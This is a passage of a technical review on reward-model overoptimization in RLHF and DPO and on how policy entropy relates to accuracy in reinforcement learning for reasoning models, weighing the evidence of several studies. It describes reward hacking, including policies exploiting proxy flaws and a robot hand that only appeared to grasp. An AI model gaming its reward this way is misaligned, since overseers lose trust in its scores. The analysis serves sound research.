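Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy and found little sign that the larger policy exploited the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy started from a higher true reward and had less to gain, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same. Results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

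*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a different kind of training. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with a list of criteria and rewarded the policy for each criterion it judged the response to meet. A panel of three much stronger models checked those judgments. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three. Neither experiment supports the idea that overoptimization is a weakness of small policies, or that scale makes it much worse.

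Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping the training early would. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

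In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline in true reward when they used a single reward model trained on noisy labels. The final true reward was considerably lower as a result, as one would expect if the penalty stops the policy before its true reward peaks.

PPO limits the size of each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why. If the difference is real, true reward depends on how the policy changes during training as well as on its KL divergence from the initial policy.

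### Is KL divergence the right yardstick?

Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. PPO therefore needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak true reward and to decline from it. At 10 nats, a best-of-n policy can be well past its peak while a PPO policy has barely begun to improve.

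Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, for instance by adopting a different but equally good phrasing, which increases its divergence without changing either score. A very small but well-aimed change can also have a large effect on behaviour. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, but reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy score for the same gain in the gold score, and later brings the gold score to a higher peak.

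This limits how far the formulas can be used to predict the effects of interventions. Within one method and set-up, distance tracks the progress of optimization very well, but moving a policy the same distance by other means would not necessarily produce the same reward.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that distances add up, and that every round has the same α and β. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

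R = d (α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the training into k rounds adds βd log k to the predicted gain. In the example above, a single round to d = 7.39 gains 1.48 standard deviations, and four rounds to the same total distance gain 3.53. A hundred rounds would gain 8.3, which is hard to believe. The predicted gain keeps growing as the rounds get shorter because the formula's slope is infinite at the origin, so the benefit comes largely from the region where the formula is known to be wrong. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and said that it could hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

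Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF on a small scale. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their smallest proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the true reward. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated new pairs of responses, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers used PPO to train a policy against a new proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

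Overoptimization tended to shrink from one round to the next, whereas the repeated-rounds formula, which holds α and β constant, predicts the same rise and fall in every round. Fresh comparisons did help, as the formula predicts. The proxies improved because they were trained on comparisons of responses from the current policy, and combining the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. The gains in true reward mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Restarting each round from the initial policy was robust, whereas policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage. The formula also assumes that distances add across rounds, with every round building on the last, and neither this assumption nor that of constant coefficients describes these runs.

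### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons to make the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the initial policy. The log-ratio log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)] replaces the reward. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, apply different loss functions to the same quantity.

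Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with seven settings for how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Instead of a gold reward, they used win rates, with GPT-4 judging whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

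Under all three methods, the win rates rose and then fell as the distance d increased. Some of the loosely constrained runs peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. Rafailov and colleagues fitted d (α − β log d) to the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

This support for the logarithm is weaker than it seems, because the comparison was with a weak alternative. A quadratic in d, which is the form Gao and colleagues gave for best-of-n apart from a possible constant term, fitted about as well. The data therefore support using √KL rather than KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of the two overoptimization formulas is better. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about three percentage points near 50%, so a small difference in curvature would be hard to detect.

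Model size had a much larger effect than in the OpenAI experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This may be consistent with the OpenAI results, because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the decline.

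DPO in its basic form never scores new responses, so the usual explanation of overoptimization, that the reward model overrates some of the policy's new responses, does not directly apply. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to what the comparisons leave undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. If the initial policy gives those two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy can give each a probability of 50%, or give each 1% and put the remaining 98% on the third response, which appears in no comparison. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

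*RePO* (2025) used the same equation but replaced distance from the initial policy with a different variable. RePO is a variant of DPO that ignores a comparison once the policy separates the two responses by more than a chosen margin. Here d is the average margin between preferred and rejected responses, in log-probability per token, and GPT-4 win rates again stand in for the true reward. The equation fitted well across six margin settings. Because it has two free constants and also fits against a quite different variable, it is probably a convenient description of single-humped curves, and its good fit is little evidence of anything particular to KL divergence.

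### Reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested whether improving the reward signal removes the decline. They first reproduced the rise and fall with public models: a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion. They also reversed 25% of the labels to make them more realistic, since human annotators often disagree. Without this noise, they found the decline in best-of-n hard to observe, even at n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The quality of the labels evidently affects how early the decline appears.

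They then trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and combined the scores in three ways. One was the average. Another was the minimum, so that a response scored well only if every proxy liked it. The third was the average minus a penalty on the variance,

score = mean − λ · variance,

which lowers the score of responses that the proxies disagree about. In best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the variance penalty removed the decline over the range tested, with or without label noise. Averaging did so only when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, all three improved the final true reward by about 75% over a single proxy.

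Under PPO, the two cautious scores reduced the decline in true reward but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, removed it without noticeably reducing performance, and true reward stayed close to its best even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single proxy had needed a penalty 20 times as strong. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that true reward also fell under ordinary PPO in another family of models, and that an ensemble that needed less computation, one network with three output layers, reduced the fall.

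In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pre-trained five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pre-training chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased this disagreement.

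Ensembles worked better when their members had different pre-training. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the initial policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning.

But all the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. In the assistant task of Eisenstein and colleagues, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. In the preference data it was 8%, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and dropped their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging the members' scores nor penalizing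 disagreement could prevent them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy converges to the one that best satisfies the members' shared bias.

Particular errors in the reward signal thus cause the decline, which can shrink or vanish when those errors do. An imperfect proxy need not make the true reward rise and then fall. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n can only improve the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example in reporting a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions.

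It is unclear from these repeat measurements whether the coefficients found at OpenAI hold elsewhere, because the studies use different measures. Some report true reward in standard deviations and others in win rates. They also estimate KL divergence differently. For PPO, Coste and colleagues used the average of half the squared log-ratio, which is accurate only while the two policies remain close. Several model families show the same rise and fall in true reward. The logarithmic form has had far fewer tests, and none of them clearly distinguishes it from similar functional forms.

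### Accuracy does not guarantee a good reward

If the decline comes from errors in the proxy, the proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons should indicate how far it can be optimized before the true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. It would have been a useful simplification, since measuring validation loss takes less compute than measuring a whole optimization curve.

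Of the five proxy reward models in one ensemble of Coste and colleagues, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. This counts against the idea that lower validation loss means less overoptimization, but the differences in loss were small, so the result could be due to chance.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report a larger contrast. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some answer immediately, and others write out their reasoning first. These proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on labels from a gold model with 32 billion. At every size, the reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often on held-out pairs of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with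 the models that answered immediately reached a higher peak quality, as rated by the gold model.

A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had learned from gold labels reached a gold rating of 803 (an Elo rating, computed from pairwise contests as in chess), then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy trained with the same judge before the judge had learned from any gold labels peaked lower but ended higher, at 542.

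The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the reversal. But the reversal shows that held-out accuracy cannot substitute for α and β when the reward models come from different training procedures. Accuracy measures the average error on a fixed set of responses, but training pushes the policy toward the responses with the largest error, which may be absent from that set.

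### From a gold model to human judgement

A synthetic true reward is useful because it can be measured. It gives the same response the same score every time and can score tens of thousands of responses per prompt. The experiments show that optimizing against a proxy trained to imitate this reward can raise the true reward at first and lower it later, even when the labels are noise-free and consistent. They can also isolate causes, because the synthetic reward stays fixed while the proxy model grows.

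However, these experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their design leaves out is the gap between labels and what people really want. People may prefer a response that only appears to do what they asked. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such judgements would learn the same mistake, and its score would still be treated as the true reward. For example, in the riddle about holes and water, the gold model rated the pothole answer slightly above "A sponge".

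The gold model is also a neural network trained on limited data. At a large KL divergence, the policy writes responses unlike any in that data, so the gold score is an extrapolation, as the proxy score is. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their gold model agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this does not show that it can judge stories written by a heavily optimized policy. They repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, and the result was inconclusive.

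Errors shared by the gold and proxy reward models probably make the synthetic curves too optimistic in some respects. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, and again with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization. An evaluator that shares training data or architecture with the proxy tends to miss the flaws they have in common, and in the OpenAI experiments the gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture.

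Other features of the design could affect the results in either direction. Human annotators agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time, according to studies that Coste and colleagues cite, and similar noise made the decline easier to see in their experiments. A small network may imitate another network's preferences more easily than a person's, or less easily if those preferences are arbitrary. In all of these studies, a model (a gold reward model, GPT-4 or PaLM 2) supplied the final score. No one has measured α and β for human judges, or the distance at which people would begin to prefer the earlier policy.

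## Records of ordinary training runs: reward against policy entropy

With verifiable rewards, researchers can track accuracy directly during ordinary training, without a gold model. In May 2025, Ganqu Cui, Yuchen Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy and policy entropy together. Their paper, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposes that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy, at a rate fixed by a formula with two constants. The evidence for the formula is observational, since they recorded both quantities during training and set neither directly.

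### Eleven models without entropy control

Cui and colleagues trained eleven open base models on mathematics and coding. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters: five from the Qwen2.5 family, three from Mistral, two from LLaMA, and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The main fits used GRPO runs, and some other runs used different algorithms. The objective had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so no term in it worked to keep entropy up. In each round, the policy generated eight responses to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers discarded prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

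Cui and colleagues computed entropy on batches of training prompts, and accuracy on separate test sets such as MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (a demanding American school contest). They also matched the training problems to the model, so for mathematics the Qwen models and the largest Mistral model trained on one collection, while the other models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An entropy of 0.3 nats for a Qwen model therefore may not be comparable to the same value for a LLaMA model.

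In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, these shares had reached 94% and 93%.

Other groups have seen the same broad pattern. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) describes a rapid rise in performance as entropy falls, then a plateau, in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy declines smoothly from step to step. *PAEC* (2026) reports the early drop in entropy under plain GRPO and under three methods designed to control entropy.

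### The formula and its ceiling

Cui and colleagues fitted each run with

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on the test problems and a and b are positive constants. Since exp(H) is the effective number of next-token options, accuracy falls in a straight line as that number grows, and each additional option costs a. (The number is a geometric average over tokens. If nine tokens in ten are certain and the tenth is an even choice among four, it is 1.15, although the ordinary average is 1.3.)

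With the invented values a = 0.365 and b = 0.865, a policy with an entropy of 0.6 nats has 1.82 effective options and an accuracy of 20%. At zero entropy, it has one option and an accuracy of 50%. Each further drop in entropy adds less accuracy because the slope is −a exp(H). A fall of 0.01 nats adds 0.67 percentage points at the start and 0.37 near the end. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a later survey, describes a as the efficiency of converting entropy into performance. Strictly, a is the accuracy gained per effective option lost, which equals the gain per nat lost only at zero entropy.

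Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. Cui and colleagues concluded from this that further training compute would improve results little once entropy had run out. They attributed the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning, and argued that developers should manage entropy to get past it.

The fit alone cannot support that diagnosis. Zero entropy does not determine accuracy, since a policy that always gives the same wrong answer also has zero entropy. The ceiling is only a prediction for one model trained on one dataset. The extrapolation is also short. In the example, accuracy is already 48.7% when 94% of the entropy has gone, so the predicted ceiling is little more than the level at which the run flattened out. A run could also flatten because the remaining problems are too hard, or because too few prompts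 still produce the mixture of right and wrong responses that GRPO needs to learn.

At the other end, the formula must fail for very uncertain policies. With the example's constants it gives a negative accuracy above 0.86 nats.

### Forecasts from the first 36 steps

Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and forecast the next 200. The root-mean-square error averaged 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for coding. At the final step, the error was 0.5 points for mathematics and 1.9 for coding.

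These errors are small, but the task was easier than it sounds. The 36 steps made up 15% of the training, and on the eleven-model average, more than three-quarters of the gain arrives in the first 8%. If the Qwen runs were typical, those 36 steps already contained most of the rise. For a model that gains 30 points in all, only the last seven or so were left to predict. The formula also doesn't include time, so a forecast for a particular step requires the entropy at that step, though a forecast of the ceiling does not.

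On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all gave the same curve, although they estimate advantages differently. Across the five Qwen2.5 sizes, the constants a and b each changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The formula also fitted instruction-tuned Qwen models. Using a different training set changed the constants, and Cui and colleagues took them to reflect both the model and its data.

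### Exponential or straight line?

Over the relevant range of entropies, exp(H) is only slightly curved. The table compares the invented example with a straight line through its two endpoints.

| Entropy (nats) | Effective options | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.82 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.45 | 1.57 | 29.3% | 27.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.35 | 37.2% | 35.0% |
| 0.15 | 1.16 | 44.1% | 42.5% |
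| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gap is widest near 0.31 nats, where it reaches 2.2 points, or about 7.5% of the total rise. A least-squares line fits even better. If the measurements lay exactly on the exponential and were spread evenly over the range, this line would have a root-mean-square error of 0.7 points and explain 99.4% of their variance. For comparison, accuracy measured from one response to each of 500 problems has a standard error of up to 2.2 points.

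The curvature is even harder to detect in models that start with lower entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin, Gao and colleagues, reports a starting entropy of 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between that value and zero, the exponential departs from a straight line by less than 5% of its total rise.

The eleven-model averages don't settle whether a straight line or an exponential fits better. When 73% of the entropy has gone, a straight line predicts 73% of the gain and an exponential starting from 0.6 nats predicts 79%; the recorded share was 76%. When 94% has gone, the predictions are 94% and 96%, and the recorded share was 93%. This check is crude, because averaging over models with different starting entropies blurs any curvature, but it gives no reason to prefer the exponential.

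Extrapolation is a stricter test than goodness of fit. A straight line fitted to the example between 0.6 and 0.15 nats and extended to zero entropy would put the ceiling about three points too high. If the Qwen runs covered a similar range, the forecast error of 0.5 points on final mathematics scores would be evidence against a straight line, and the 1.9-point error for coding would be weaker evidence. Cui and colleagues do not report how accurate a straight line would have been on the same forecasts.

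Accuracy has a ceiling on any curve where it rises as entropy falls and stays finite at zero entropy. The exponential form affects only where that ceiling lies.

### Two quantities that share a clock

A smooth curve between two quantities is weak evidence of a connection when both of them change steadily with training. Suppose that entropy decays towards zero and accuracy approaches a limit A, each at its own pace and with no influence on the other:

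H(t) = H₀ exp(−t/τ), R(t) = A − G exp(−t/σ).

Here t is the training step, H₀ the initial entropy, G the total gain in accuracy, and τ and σ the two time scales. Solving the first equation for t and substituting into the second gives

R = A − G (H/H₀)^(τ/σ).

Eliminating time leaves a relation that looks like a law connecting accuracy to entropy. If accuracy and entropy settle at the same rate, the relation is a straight line. If accuracy settles somewhat faster, the line bends in the same direction as the exponential fit. With H₀ = 0.6, A = 50%, G = 30 points and τ/σ = 1.23, it stays within 0.6 points of the exponential in the table from 0.6 nats to zero. Two hundred measurements from such a run would lie close to the curve because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they provide much less evidence than two hundred independent measurements would.

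Describing training as trading entropy for reward can mislead even when the two are related. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one of them correct. As training raises the probability of the correct response from 50% to 80% to 95%, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50 to 0.20 nats. Accuracy and entropy are both computed from the same probability, so entropy is not being used up to gain accuracy. If the correct response starts with a probability of 10%, entropy must first rise from 0.33 to 0.69 nats before it can fall.

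The agreement between algorithms is evidence against the simplest version of the clock argument. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME may learn at different speeds, and if entropy and accuracy each changed independently with training time, switching algorithms would probably shift one relative to the other. It is more likely that both follow some common measure of progress. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports a similar pattern within a single run, where entropy on four mathematics test sets declined along nearly the same path. This helps explain why entropy on the training prompts can track accuracy on other problems. But a common cause would produce the same agreement without either one causing the other.

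### Runs that leave the curve

Several later papers take the formula as established without fitting it again. For example, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite it as a predictable relationship in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, then design schedules for raising and lowering entropy. Cui and colleagues were more careful, describing the predictability as "not arguably universal" and noting that other groups had seen different entropy patterns when using different models or training on responses from outside the current policy.

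Training on a model's own confidence produces the clearest departure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, removed the checker and rewarded confidence instead. One of their three rewards, self-certainty, is higher the further the next-token distributions lie from uniform. Policy entropy fell steadily, as one would expect. Accuracy on MATH500 under this reward went as follows:

| Training step | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math |
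|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

No positive a and b can fit the first two models, because under the formula accuracy rises for as long as entropy falls. The third model, already specialised in mathematics, kept improving. Qwen3-4B, when rewarded for low token entropy, also improved for most of its run, going from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, although its score on the harder AIME 2025 fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. These runs fall outside the conditions of the original fit because they had no checker and included a small KL penalty. They show that a fall in entropy is not enough to raise accuracy, since the effect depends on what the model is becoming certain about.

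Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the early gain came from. Out of about 500 answers by Qwen2.5-3B, the number in the wrong format dropped from 67 to 3 in the first 20 steps. The number of correct answers, regardless of format, only went from 291 to 289, then fell to 261 by step 40. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.) The model had mostly learned to put its answers where the marking program could find them. Learning a fixed format plausibly both lowers entropy and raises the score, so it is a good candidate for a common cause of the two changes in ordinary runs too, at least in the first few dozen steps of training a base model.

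Accuracy can also improve while entropy rises. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip. Entropy fell under the usual PPO-style limit on each update. Without the limit, entropy rose and accuracy on MATH500 often improved. When the same model trained on harder contest problems, still with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. Why random rewards should help is disputed, and other researchers attribute the gains partly to flaws in evaluation. But the direction of the relation between entropy and accuracy evidently varies with the training set-up, and the paper concludes that entropy does not determine performance.

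In a setting closer to ordinary practice, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and computed rank correlations between entropy and accuracy. If a run followed the formula, the correlation would be −1. They found −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but between −0.15 and 0.09 on four of the five mathematics tests, 0.42 on the fifth, AIME 2024, and 0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Accuracy also kept rising in runs that held entropy near its starting level, both in this study and in *Beyond Pass@1* (2025).

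A correlation can be weak because noise hides the trend once a run has levelled off, or because runs with different settings are mixed together. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not help much, because it covers GRPO and several variants and its coefficients appear to come from only six data points. With so few points, even its strongest correlation with average accuracy, −0.83 on IF-Eval, does not reach the usual threshold for significance.

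Jin and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on smaller sets of problems. With the full data, it finished at an entropy of 0.118 nats and averaged 44.1% on the mathematics tests. With 616 problems drawn from a few clusters of similar ones, it finished at 0.024 nats and averaged 45.1%. With 616 drawn at random, it finished at nearly the same entropy, 0.029 nats, but averaged only 41.2%. The comparison is loose because the accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint and the entropies from its last step. These results do not contradict Cui and colleagues, who allow a and b to vary with the training data, but they do mean that a developer cannot infer a model's accuracy from its entropy without first fitting these constants to that model and dataset.

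## Interventions: does reward follow when entropy is changed?

On the fitted curve, R = −a exp(H) + b, accuracy is highest where entropy is lowest. Cui and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to keep entropy high, so that the policy can keep learning after an ordinary run would have levelled off. This advice would fail if the curve described cause and effect, because keeping entropy high would then keep accuracy low. If a run keeps its entropy high and still reaches higher accuracy than the ordinary run, it lies off the curve, and its success is evidence for the advice and against the formula.

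### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The traditional way to keep a policy uncertain is to add its entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity that training maximises. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs.

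A penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy also held entropy steady, and accuracy got worse, which is the direction the curve implies. But the penalty limits every change to the policy, including useful ones, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of entropy itself.

### Restraining a few tokens: Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues then tried to act only on the tokens that drive entropy down. An update lowers entropy when it makes likely tokens likelier or unlikely tokens rarer. They therefore gave each token in a batch a score,

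score = (log π − batch average of log π) × (A − batch average of A),

where π is the token's probability and A its advantage. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

*Clip-Cov* randomly selects tokens that score between 1 and 5 (2 for every 10,000 tokens in the batch) and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* selects the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model, or 0.02% for the 32B model, and penalises any change in their probabilities from when the policy generated the responses. All other tokens train as usual.

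The highest-scoring tokens are probably unlikely tokens in wrong responses, not confident tokens in correct ones. The average log-probability of sampled tokens equals minus the entropy, so at an entropy of 0.4 nats, even a token with probability 1 is only 0.4 above the average. With eight responses per prompt, GRPO's advantage cannot exceed about 2.6, so a likely token in a correct response scores at most about 1. Higher scores must come from unlikely tokens in wrong responses. For example, a token with probability 1% and an advantage of −1 scores about 4.2. Both methods mainly stop training from making such tokens even less likely.

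The table gives accuracies in percent. Clip-Higher is the asymmetric clipping described below.

| Method | 7B, average of seven tests | 32B, average of seven tests | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov's average gains over GRPO are 2.0 percentage points for the 7B model and 6.4 for the 32B model. The printed averages are not plain means of the seven scores. If they were, Clip-Cov would outperform KL-Cov on the 7B model, with a gain of 2.7 points. Most of the 32B gain comes from the two AIME contests, where accuracy rose by about 15 points each, while accuracy on MATH500 barely changed.

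These runs do not fit the earlier curve relating entropy to accuracy. KL-Cov's entropy was still more than ten times higher than GRPO's after GRPO's had flattened out. On that curve, with the invented coefficients used earlier (a = 0.365 and b = 0.865), a rise from 0.02 to 0.2 nats would lower accuracy by about seven points, but KL-Cov gained accuracy. Cui and colleagues could set the level of entropy by changing how many tokens they clipped or how heavily they penalised them, but they saw no relationship between that level and accuracy.

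Other groups have had mixed results with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.0% on five mathematics tests with GRPO, 45.0% with Clip-Cov and 43.5% with KL-Cov. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods using one seed and one answer per problem. KL-Cov scored 4.0 points higher than GRPO on a 7B model and 1.1 points lower on a 3B model. Clip-Cov scored highest on the 3B model, but on the 7B model its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer.

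### What the old ceiling belonged to

GRPO's entropy had fallen nearly to zero on the 32B model, so its average of 45.8% should be close to the formula's ceiling for that run, b − a. KL-Cov reached 52.2% from the same base model and training problems, with some entropy remaining. The model and the data alone therefore can't determine a and b.

GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all followed the same curve, but none of them restrains the tokens that drive entropy down. The constants therefore depend on the model, the data and the update rule together. A developer can use b − a to decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict what the model could learn under another method.

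It is also unclear whether each new recipe has its own curve relating accuracy to entropy. If a method holds entropy constant while accuracy climbs, the same entropy corresponds to many accuracies, and no choice of a and b can fit them all.

### Asymmetric clipping

PPO and GRPO limit the relative change in a token's probability, normally to 20%, so rare tokens can change much less in absolute terms. A token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before the limit applies, but a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A rare token that happened to lead to a correct answer therefore gains very little probability from each batch.

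DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, raises the upper clipping limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, a change called Clip-Higher. *DLER* (2025) found that the tokens caught by the ordinary upper limit are often transition words that begin a new step of reasoning. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated that the updates stopped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy and those stopped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

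In experiments reported in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clipping at the upper limit reduced entropy and clipping at the lower limit raised it, with both true and random rewards. The results were averaged over three seeds. The effect of clipping on entropy is among the best-established findings in this area.

Clip-Higher's effect on accuracy is much less clear than its effect on entropy. In Cui and colleagues' runs, it added 0.2 points on the 7B model and 1.4 on the 32B model, and accuracy improved early in training but declined late. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, it left entropy 30 times as high as ordinary GRPO did (0.54 against 0.018 nats), but average accuracy on mathematics was a point lower.

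### Steering the whole entropy curve

All these methods raise entropy without controlling its final level. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, describe Entrocraft, a controller that steers entropy along a chosen schedule. The policy answers each question several times, and the controller compares the batch's entropy with a target range. If entropy is too low, it discards the responses with positive advantages, so the policy learns only from its failures. If entropy is too high, it discards the responses with negative advantages. If entropy is within the range, it keeps all the responses. This works because training on a response that the policy already finds likely usually lowers entropy when the advantage is positive and raises it when the advantage is negative.

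Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 samples with three schedules for the entropy target. With the target fixed at 0.5 nats, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples, probably because a policy that is usually right produces too few wrong responses for the controller to use in raising entropy. Training stayed stable under the other two schedules, which lowered the target from between 0.6 and 0.7 nats to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the linear schedule did slightly better than the cosine one. The next table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, in percent, with the linear schedule.

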